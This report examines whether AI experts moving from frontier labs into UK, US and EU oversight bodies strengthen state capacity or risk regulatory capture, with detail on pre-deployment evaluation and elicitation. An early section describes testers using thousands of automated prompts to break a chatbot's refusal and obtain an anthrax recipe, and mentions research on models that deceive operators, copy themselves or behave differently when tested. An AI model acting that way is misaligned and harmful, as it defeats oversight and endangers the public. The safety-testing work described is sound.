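# AI experts who move from industry into government: state capacity or regulatory capture?

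## Who oversees frontier AI, and who moves into government

Governments that oversee advanced artificial intelligence recruit some of their staff from the companies that build it. A small number of companies, known as frontier labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can help draft a letter, repair software or plan an experiment. Since 2023 Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a public body to test frontier models, advise politicians about them or, in the EU's case, regulate them. These bodies need people with inside knowledge of the models, and frontier labs are the obvious place to find them. In this report, "lab alumni" are people who have worked at a frontier lab and then joined a government.

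### What a pre-deployment evaluation involves

Much of the demand for such people comes from pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. The company gives outside testers access to the model, and they try to find out what a determined person could get it to do and whether its safeguards would stop that person.

Britain's science ministry listed what such tests should cover in the founding paper of its own testing body, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The list has four areas:

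- capabilities that could help an attacker, for instance in cybercrime, biological or chemical weapons, or disinformation;
- effects on society, such as manipulation, bias and psychological harm, some of which testers can study only after release;
- the strength of the model's safeguards and of the system's security;
- loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

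To measure a capability, testers often set a task whose difficulty for humans they already know. One British test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours. To test a safeguard, testers try repeatedly to break it. A New York Times reporter watched four specialists ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The chatbot declined, so they ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. Testers who find such a weakness report it to the company, whose engineers try to fix it and report back.

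A tester who had stopped at the first refusal would have recorded the model as safe. Technical staff matter mainly because a reassuring result is only as reliable as the testers are skilled. The British ministry's paper uses the term "evaluation-capability gap" for cases where testers underestimate what a system can do. The gap has become harder to close as companies release agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, said in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that older methods check whether an agent booked the right flight, but a tester who never reads the steps in between will miss a serious mistake along the way. British government researchers are also studying whether some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

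Overseeing frontier AI requires more than experience at an AI lab. Judging whether an anthrax recipe would work, for example, takes a biologist. The ministry argued in 2023 that only governments could run certain national-security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. But it also observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top companies, and that outsiders could not verify the results. Experience in testing these systems was therefore concentrated in the firms that governments wanted to check.

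The ministry wrote that its institute would not declare any system "safe" and would take no responsibility for release decisions, so a good result is not a licence to release a system. The three bodies differ a good deal in whether anyone in government can act on a bad result.

### The three oversight bodies

**UK AISI.** Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park, as the next step after the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a directorate of the science ministry, not a separate agency. The New York Times put its workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026; the institute itself reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million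 a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. The autumn 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The institute has no regulatory power. Companies choose whether to give it access, and they do not tell its researchers how they trained their leading models. Access remained voluntary even after the government's tone changed markedly. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was nearing "a dangerous tipping point". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announced an offer of the institute's expertise to companies for independent evaluation.

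**CAISI.** The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, when leading companies volunteered to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said it would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, and that autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. (CAISI is used below for every period.) NIST (2025) described the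 centre as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. It cannot compel a lab to submit a model and works through voluntary agreements. It needs no agreement to evaluate a model that anyone can download, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April 2026. It also helps the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI systems that federal offices may buy. The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny", and it has had no permanent director since the last one resigned in 2026.

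**The EU AI Office.** The European Commission launched this office in 2024 to implement the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and above all to supervise providers of general-purpose models. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament, which said that the office has more than 140 staff and that over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Most of the others do different work; the European Commission's *European AI Office* lists units for robotics, innovation policy and health as well as safety and compliance. The evidence on funding is less exact. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Pour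 Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The office's legal powers have no British or American equivalent. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model directly (with access to source code if necessary) and appoint independent experts to help. It can order a company to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, is more than €9 billion.

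CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. That roughly matches the British figure of £66 million, which is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May. Britain's new Budget money will widen the difference unless Congress responds. The British body is the better funded of the two testers but has no power to compel anyone. The only body with that power relies on a safety unit of some 40 people.

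Industry has also called for better-funded testers. techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology industry, asked the government for more UK AISI funding and welcomed the result. OpenAI urged American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The requests alone do not show whether industry values competent testing or does not mind a tester that cannot give orders.

### Who moves

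"People from industry" is a loose description. It takes in at least four groups, with different skills and different ties to the companies.

Research scientists and engineers have built or tested models themselves, so they bring the practical knowledge that pre-deployment evaluations depend on. Pawan Mudigonda, a research director at UK AISI, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind on the team behind AlphaEvolve, a system that designs algorithms. Below the senior leadership, UK AISI pays at most £145,000 a year, and according to The New York Times many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some of them call their time in government a "tour of duty", which suggests they see it as temporary.

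Lab policy staff work on how a company governs itself and what it tells governments. Jade Leung, who led the governance team at OpenAI, later played a leading part in setting up UK AISI. People with this background may never have trained a model, but they know how a lab makes decisions and which commitments it would find burdensome. This knowledge is useful to a regulator, but policy staff are also the most likely to have argued a company's case as part of their job.

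Investors and executives bring commercial experience and often hold shares. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. At the start of Trump's second term, the venture capitalist David Sacks became the White House's AI czar and Sriram Krishnan, also a venture capitalist, became its senior AI policy adviser. Both stepped down in 2026, though Sacks now sits on the president's technology advisory council. The Associated Press noted that their expertise was in technology investments, not the technical evaluation of models. An investor who owns part of a lab but has never worked in one is not strictly a lab alumnus. The argument that governments must hire engineers because nobody else can run the tests does not apply to investors, whatever their other merits.

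Secondees work in government for a fixed period and then go back to the employer that lent them, so for a secondee from a lab, returning to industry is a term of the arrangement. Governments can also second staff to each other. UK AISI and Australia's new AI Safety Institute have agreed to exchange staff, as ITPro reported in *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*, and an official who moves between two governments brings outside experience without being on loan from a company.

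Many people in these bodies belong to none of the four groups. Xander Davies, who leads the British red team (the specialists who simulate attacks), joined after studying at Harvard and passed up a technology job in San Francisco. Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute says its technical staff have experience from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", a description too general to show how many of them once worked for the companies whose models they test.

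### The jobs they take

Where a person came from is half of the matter. The other half is what the new job allows that person to decide.

A **tester** chooses which dangers to look for, how hard to test for them, and when a finding is serious enough to report. Testers at UK AISI and CAISI cannot block a release, but they can have considerable influence by shaping what politicians believe. Burnham's warning of November 2026, for example, drew on a letter in which UK AISI told him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. A tester's errors of judgement may be hard for anyone else to notice, because so few outsiders can repeat the work.

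A **rule-writer** turns such judgements into standards. UK AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and CAISI helps industry develop voluntary ones. The EU AI Office draws up codes of practice with leading developers, academics and other experts. Most of the large labs have signed its code for general-purpose models, though Meta is the most prominent exception. In this role, a former lab employee's view of what is practical can end up in a text that binds, or at least guides, the whole industry.

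An **enforcer** decides whether to act against a particular company. Of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office offers this job, which leaves room for discretion. Under the AI Act, officials can open a "structured dialogue" with a provider, and the Commission can then accept binding commitments and close the matter without a fine. A former Google engineer is in a more delicate position when helping to decide whether Google's commitments are good enough than when writing test software.

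A **political adviser** has no formal power over any lab but has the attention of a president or prime minister, usually on every aspect of AI. An adviser can also hold other jobs. Until the end of September 2026, Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and UK AISI's chief technology officer. When she stepped back from those roles, the AI minister thanked her in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) for building the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. She remains the institute's vice-chair and advises the government's AI Taskforce on security. Such an adviser has to weigh safety against growth, which cannot be settled by technical tests.

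Supporters of these appointments argue that a government without lab alumni cannot understand or test frontier models, and so has to rely on what the companies say about them. Critics answer that these recruits bring the industry's assumptions with them, soften oversight from within, and may hope to return to a lab. Both sides want a state that can check the companies, but they disagree about whether hiring from those companies helps.

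## What state capacity and regulatory capture mean

State capacity is a government's ability to understand a problem, verify claims about it, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence repeatedly shifts public decisions away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. An oversight body can lack capacity without being captured, and a very capable one can still serve the industry.

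### The four parts of state capacity

Suppose a company tells a government that its new model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. To understand the claim, officials need to know what kinds of help would matter to an attacker and how a safeguard might fail. To verify it, they need access to the model, computing power and staff who can attack the safeguards as hard as a real attacker would. Someone with the authority to do so must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Carrying out that decision may take legal power over the company, money and staff.

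A body can have some of these abilities without the others. UK AISI and CAISI are better placed to understand and verify than to carry out a decision, because neither can compel a company. The EU AI Office has the legal powers, but its small safety unit still has to work out whether a company's answers are true.

Different offices can also be responsible for different parts of state capacity. In Britain, testers find dangers and ministers decide what to do about them, so the state's capacity depends partly on whether ministers receive the findings in a form they can use.

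Hiring lab alumni mainly improves understanding and verification. Hiring a former OpenAI engineer, for example, does not give the government legal power to demand documents. Better tests are evidence that those two parts of state capacity have improved, but they don't show much about whether the government can act on the results.

### Where the idea of capture comes from

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry may want to use the state's power to coerce people, which no company has, to obtain subsidies, barriers against new rivals, restrictions on substitute products or official price-fixing. Stigler expected industries to prefer entry barriers over cash subsidies, because new entrants would soon claim a share of the cash. He pointed out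 that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator at the time, had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's most detailed case was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, he found that limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long (trucks competed poorly over long distances) and where the roads were good. The first two patterns suggest pressure from organised interests. The third could also result from officials wanting to protect the roads.

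Stigler allowed that some rules do burden an industry, but he considered them exceptional. As Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although few serious discussions of capture now leave him out.

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews later economists' models of how the influence works, including revolving doors, lobbying through information and coercive pressure. It uses a model with three levels, usually politicians, a regulator and a firm in this kind of work. The regulator learns things about the firm that the politicians cannot see, and the firm gains if the regulator keeps quiet. A government tester who has studied an unreleased AI model is in much the same position as the regulator.

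### What a charge of capture has to show

The legal scholar David Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, called capture a "much-abused" idea and asked for more rigour in its use. The fullest attempt to supply that rigour comes from two Harvard professors, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as a result or process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

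- state what the public interest is, in terms that someone else could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted intentionally to bring about the move, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Many accusations fail on the last point. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote a letter advising a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway regulator, because it would come to take the "business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one interested person predicted capture. They also discuss a commissioner at the American telecommunications regulator who was a pivotal vote in a series of decisions that pleased the industry, then left in 2011 for a senior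 job at Comcast, which the regulator oversaw. They treat capture as a plausible explanation, but one that the sequence of events does not establish.

The first requirement is harder to meet than it looks. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the laws a legislature has passed as one measure of the public interest. That works fairly well for the EU AI Office, which has the AI Act to apply, but less well for UK AISI, where the nearest equivalent is the ministry's founding paper. Even experts disagree on the aims of AI policy. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, research and civil society in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The experts named 14 public-interest goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the experts agreed much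 less on the other goals, which included innovation, privacy and competitiveness.

The requirement to show intent is the most disputable part of the test. Companies rarely write down that they mean to defeat the public interest, and Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, but they consider false accusations the more common error. Wei and colleagues use a less demanding test, which requires that industry influence led to a policy outcome against the public interest through an identifiable mechanism. Even so, most of their interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many worried about how much influence industry had.

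The lower bar seems more suitable for judging an oversight body, since outsiders can observe contacts and decisions more easily than motives. Intent still matters for assigning blame and for choosing a remedy, because a rule against gifts won't change the decisions of an official who sincerely agrees with the donor.

### Material, cultural and information capture

The types of capture differ in how the industry's influence reaches the official.

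**Material capture** works through self-interest. An official may take a bribe or hope for a better-paid job in the industry. An agency may depend for its funds on the companies it regulates, or on legislators whom those companies support. A company may also threaten a regulator with years of litigation over a strict decision. Legal scholar James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) cites a definition of this type of capture in which regulators act from self-interest and choose policies that an informed public would not support.

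**Cultural capture** works through shared identity, status and social ties. The official makes no bargain, does no conscious favour and believes the decision is right. Carpenter and Moss accept that this can happen but require the same standard of evidence as for a bribe. They count a general change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and companies deliberately brought it about for their own benefit.

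This makes lab alumni hard to classify. A researcher may bring a former employer's assumptions into government even if the employer never planned the move. Under Carpenter and Moss's strict test, that is bias, and it becomes capture only if a company sets out to create or use it. Wei and colleagues' account is broader and includes companies that create new social dynamics or take advantage of existing ones. A lab that keeps inviting its former staff to private briefings because it knows they will be sympathetic would fit that description.

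**Information capture** arises because the regulator depends on the industry for the facts it needs. Kwak quotes the law professor Nicholas Bagley, who said that an agency acting in good faith may "lack the means or ability to review that information skeptically". The term originally had a different emphasis. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, used it for participants who overwhelm an agency with more complex information than it can absorb. So a company can mislead an oversight body by sending too little information, or so much that its staff can't find what matters.

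A regulator can depend on a company's data without being captured, as a hospital inspector relies on the hospital's records. Dependence becomes capture when the industry uses it, for instance by choosing what to disclose, and decisions repeatedly move in the industry's favour as a result.

### Degree and direction

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. Carpenter and Moss distinguish the two by their effect on the public, not by officials' motives, so an official who thinks only of the industry may still produce weak capture. In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that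 strong capture is far less common.

The distinction was made for regulators, but it can also apply to bodies that only test. A tester that plays down some weaknesses to keep a lab's goodwill, but still gets other serious ones fixed, would be weakly captured. A tester whose reassuring reports led ministers to drop other precautions could leave the public worse off than having no tester.

Stigler was mostly concerned with industries that obtain rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Critics who say that lab alumni soften oversight as officials usually mean corrosive capture. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also feared that capture would lead to weak AI rules or none. In the wider AI debate, however, people often use "regulatory capture" for the opposite complaint, that large companies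 want strict rules that small rivals cannot afford. An accusation of capture is hard to assess until the accuser says which kind they mean.

### Outcomes that resemble capture

An official may honestly agree with a company because the company is right, or because the question is open and the company's argument is reasonable. Kwak gives the example of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under that rule, the fees would be subject only to the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its credit card business because the state's rules were favourable. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won.

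Kwak, who is very critical of the bank regulators of the period, does not think the decision to free banks from fifty sets of fee rules can safely be called capture, even though it looks like a clear case. At the time, one could argue that the change would make credit cheaper, and the regulator might have reached its reading of the law without any help from the banks. Kwak finds it much harder to defend another regulator, which let the lender IndyMac backdate an injection of capital to appear sounder than it was. That regulator failed to enforce its own rules, and no reasonable view of the public interest called for this.

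A bad result does not settle the matter either. Policies have uncertain effects, and a sensible decision can turn out badly.

**Lack of money or powers.** If CAISI misses a dangerous capability because it has too few engineers, that is a failure of capacity, even though the public loses and a company may gain. It would be evidence of capture only if the industry had worked to keep the centre small. Similarly, UK AISI cannot block a release because the government has not given it that power, and tougher testers could not change that.

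**Political direction.** Elected governments are entitled to change policy, including in ways that companies like. When the American commerce secretary told CAISI in 2025 to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", following the instruction did not make its staff captured. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation that voters have approved is less likely to count as capture than deregulation that an agency undertakes on its own initiative. Ministers and legislators can be captured too, but the evidence for that has to concern them, not the previous jobs of the people who carry out their orders.

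**Strict rules that protect large companies.** Safety rules often cost small companies proportionately more. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman, who built on Stigler's work, applied this to medicines and banking. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators can. The American banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of the market. Neither outcome shows that the rules were bad on balance or that large firms arranged them.

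In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology, such as AI, tend to entrench established firms, and that the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. The warning is reasonable, but nearly every rule helps somebody, so the fact that a company benefits from a rule is not enough to show capture. One would also have to show what the company did and what changed because of it.

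### Capacity and capture together

The table sets the two ideas against each other, using a tester who examines a model with a serious weakness.

| | Not captured | Captured |
|---|---|---|
| **High capacity** | The tester finds the weakness, reports it plainly and presses for a repair. | The tester finds the weakness, then describes it as minor because of the company's influence. |
| **Low capacity** | The tester cannot check the company's claim and tells ministers so. | The tester cannot check the company's claim and repeats it to ministers as a finding. |

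Real bodies fall somewhere between these four cases, and may do better on one model than on the next. Supporters of lab alumni most need to take the top right-hand case seriously, because greater skill does not prevent it, and an expert can even make a lenient decision look more convincing. The bottom right-hand case is the corresponding problem for critics, because a government that refuses to hire anyone from industry may keep its officials free of social ties to it and still depend on it for every fact.

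The two dimensions affect each other. Low capacity makes information capture easier, because an official who cannot test a claim has to trust somebody. Contact with industry can also raise both capacity and capture. In *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, Tai models an industry that can try to change an official's preferences in two ways. One produces only capture, while the other also produces information that reduces uncertainty about policy and so improves the regulation. In the model, the chance of winning the official over gives the industry a reason to provide more information. This is a mathematical argument and does not show how often this happens, but it suggests that cutting off all industry influence could deprive officials of information that would improve regulation.

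### Three invented officials

Suppose a government must approve every frontier model before release. A company submits a model and claims its safeguards will stop anyone from getting usable instructions for a biological weapon. By law, officials may approve the model only if the claim is true.

Ruth used to be a researcher at the company. She and a team of biologists attack the model's safeguards for three weeks and get nothing usable, so she clears it. After its release, other people's attacks also fail. The company profits from her decision, and she may well have friends there. But the decision met the legal standard, so it didn't depart from the public interest and wasn't capture. Her old job probably helped her choose the right attacks.

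**Daniel** has the same background and runs most of the same tests. He leaves out one attack, which takes thousands of automated attempts, because he honestly believes it is too expensive for a real attacker. Two months after the release, somebody uses it to obtain the instructions. Daniel was wrong, and his office failed at verification. His mistake helped his former employer, but the company did nothing to cause it, and a single mistake does not count as repeated diversion.

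Suppose, though, that Daniel learned this belief at the lab and makes the same kind of mistake with five more models. If the companies know about his blind spot and design their submissions to exploit it, this is cultural capture, even on the strict test. If they do nothing, he is biased but not captured. The public is badly served either way, so his office needs a second reviewer who learned the job somewhere else.

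Helen is a career civil servant who has never worked for a technology company and owns no shares in one. Nobody in her office can run safety tests on AI models. An AI company sends her a report of 10,000 failed attacks on its model and leaves out another set in which some succeeded. She clears the model because she has nothing else to go on. If companies keep doing this and she keeps clearing their models, the case meets all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture: there is a legal standard, her decisions depart from it, and the companies deliberately caused the departure. Helen would pass any check for conflicts of interest, but her office is a victim of information capture.

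The company might instead have reported everything it knew and missed the weakness. Helen's office would then lack capacity without being captured. She would receive the same kind of report in both cases, and she could not tell which had happened unless someone in her office, or working for it, could repeat the company's tests.

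## The case that government needs people from the labs

Helen's office could not tell an honest safety report from a selective one. Supporters of hiring lab alumni think most governments were in the same position when ChatGPT appeared. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said of advanced AI in May 2023 that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the team that became UK AISI, quoted him in its first progress report and replied that if he was right, society could not cope with the pace of AI.

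As early as 2016, Brundage and Bryson saw room for improvement in the competence of government agencies that dealt with AI (*Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*). In Britain, when Ian Hogarth arrived to chair the Taskforce in June 2023, the science ministry had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth's researchers had more than 50 years' experience between them, and he suggested this total as a possible measure of state capacity. He put it at 150 years in the second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*.

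Years of experience show what recruits bring with them, but not whether the government needed those particular people or gained from hiring them. For that, supporters have to defend four premises:

1. Sound oversight needs skill in drawing out what a model can do.
2. Much of that skill is unwritten, and the people who have it are those who have built frontier models.
3. Government cannot buy the skill well at arm's length, through contracts or partnerships.
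4. The people it hires will use the skill for the public.

### Drawing out what a model can do

How well a model does on a task depends on the instructions, tools and time it gets. Testers call the work of getting its best performance "elicitation". Examples in the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include carefully written prompts and access to outside tools. Much of the effort goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and check its own work.

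In a hypothetical example, a government requires extra safeguards before release for any model that can complete at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. An unskilled team gives a new model a plain instruction, a short time limit and one attempt at each task. The model completes 30, so the team clears it. A skilled team then tests the same model on the same tasks and notices that it often fails because it loses track of what it has already tried. The team therefore builds a scaffold that keeps notes, and allows more time and several attempts. The model now completes 60 tasks, which means it needed the extra safeguards and the unskilled team was wrong to clear it.

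The unskilled team could not have noticed the mistake from its own result. With 100 tasks, a score of 30 per cent has a statistical margin of error of about nine points either way, so 50 per cent falls well outside it. Running 1,000 tasks in the same way would shrink the margin to about three points but would not correct the score. The government could lower its threshold to allow for weak testing, but it would need a skilled team to find out how much weak testing misses. The error also tends to favour release, because poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

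Gaps of this size occur in real tests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored around 33 per cent on a set of software-repair tasks with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2 per cent. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on tasks such as web research and reading files. For Claude Opus 4.7, the choice of scaffold changed the score on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and the gap falls to 14 points if they count as failures. The weakest scaffold also had slightly different tools, so its design may not explain the whole difference. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points.

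The gain from a better set-up is hard to predict, and results on one test can be a poor guide to another. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from UK AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than testers usually allow. Average scores rose by about 12 points on a set of advanced mathematics problems and on an exam of expert knowledge, but by less than half a point on a medical test and on one of two software tests. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the token limit.

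Even skilled testers cannot show that a model is safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, made the same point in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In the invented example, a score of 60 proves that the model can cross the threshold of 50. If the skilled team had reached only 45, it could not have been sure that nobody else would reach 50.

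Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that how far a low score can be trusted depends on who the attackers are. A hundred full-time testers probably outmatch the lone terrorists they stand in for, but not the whole community of people who work on open-source models. Oversight therefore needs this skill, but experts' warnings that a model is dangerous deserve more trust than their assurances that it is safe.

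### Unwritten knowledge

A good tester knows some things that are hard to learn from a manual, such as how to tell whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because a tool broke, and when another day's work on a scaffold is likely to improve the results. Setting up the computing systems for tests is more routine, but the AI Security Institute describes much of that work as "rarely documented" and says that every team that attempts serious evaluation develops it from scratch.

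Published research is not much help to a newcomer. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models. Among the full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2 per cent disclosed whether that feature was on. Only 18.4 per cent of all full-text papers gave the date of the test.

The case is strongest for the study of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. TIME reported in January 2025 that UK AISI lacked the expertise, infrastructure and access to examine the weights of frontier models for dangers, and that researchers practised this young science mostly in private at the major companies.

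The case that government needs people from the labs is much weaker for ordinary testing. Starace is an independent researcher who used public tools, including UK AISI's free testing software. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used only three simple methods: more tokens, automatic summaries of earlier work so that a model could keep going, and repeated attempts. METR (2024), an evaluator outside both government and the labs, had already published guidance on elicitation. UK AISI has since put its own methods into a public "Engineering Playbook", which records some of the previously unwritten knowledge.

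The backgrounds of the British institute's staff also fit poorly with the claim that only people who have built frontier models have this skill. The head of its red team came from Harvard, and Jade Leung, who was responsible for designing its evaluations, came from OpenAI's governance team. Its first researchers came from DeepMind and Microsoft, but also from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and a university research centre.

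Experience with one company's models may not carry over to another's either. In a plan registered before the tests, Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for more capable models, but the results contradicted this. A scaffold that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater beat the simplest one on harder tasks with Anthropic's models, but not with Google's or OpenAI's. An engineer's hunch about the best set-up is a useful starting point, but someone still has to test the alternatives.

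### What insiders know besides testing

Former employees have a better claim to special knowledge of the companies themselves. An official who can demand documents needs to know which ones exist. Someone who has helped release a model may know that the lab keeps test results for earlier versions, records of failed safeguards, or objections from its own staff. An outsider might ask for "all safety evaluations" and receive only a polished final report. This knowledge should be most valuable at the EU AI Office, the only one of the three bodies that can demand the documents.

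Insiders can also help officials decide what to ask companies, and can help even more with judging the answers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one company's promise to put as much effort into elicitation as plausible attackers would. The company listed its techniques, including fine-tuning (extra training to improve a particular skill), and scored 75 per cent on this point. The reviewers wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers would have and how much computing power it used for fine-tuning. Outsiders thought of these questions, but a former employee would be better able to tell whether the amount of computing power the company reported was a serious effort.

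Insiders can recognise implausible claims too. If a lab tells officials that an extra test would delay a release by three months, a career civil servant has little basis for accepting or rejecting the claim. An engineer who once ran a similar test in a week can ask the lab why it would need so much longer.

A lab veteran's sense of what is practical can help a government, but it may also reflect the lab's interests. In 2023 British officials asked the labs for their models' weights. The companies considered this out of the question, and the government dropped the request when it became clear that testers could do their planned work through a chat interface. Officials privately conceded that they should never have asked, according to TIME. Someone from a lab could have told them so at the start, but it is hard to say whether that would have been expert advice or the company's negotiating position,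 especially as Irving has not ruled out asking for weights again.

### How quickly insider knowledge ages

Indirect evidence suggests that some technical knowledge goes out of date within a year. On the mathematics problems that McFadyen and colleagues used, the two oldest models tested, released in May and August 2025, stopped improving fairly early as their token budgets grew. Later models generally kept improving at larger budgets. An engineer who left a lab in the summer of 2025 and never revised their idea of how many tokens were enough could have seriously underestimated a model released the following spring. Over longer periods, the changes are more basic. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that models in early 2023 had no reasoning feature to switch off.

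Officials cannot easily keep up with AI by reading research papers. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the models in published papers lagged behind the best one available at the time of the test. They used an index of overall ability on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart. The median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about 4 points a year. Most papers did not state when the tests took place, so the researchers estimated many of the dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The models lagged in both cases, but the smaller figure is a reason not to rely too heavily on the larger one.

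Knowledge of one model's quirks may be worthless after the next release, but knowing how a lab decides to release a model, what records it keeps and how deadlines affect its safety staff should stay useful for some years, unless the company reorganises. The habit of distrusting a low score may never go out of date.

Government work can also refresh a person's testing skills. UK AISI's staff test new models from several competing companies, which few people inside a single lab could do. But the companies do not tell them how they train their leading models, so a former engineer's knowledge of training goes out of date. The chance to learn also helps keep researchers in industry. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quotes the Taskforce's second report on the prestige and learning opportunities that, along with pay, attract people to leading AI organisations.

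A government that wants current knowledge of how labs train their models will have to keep hiring people who have just left those labs. These hires will also have the most recent ties to the companies they left.

### What hiring cannot replace

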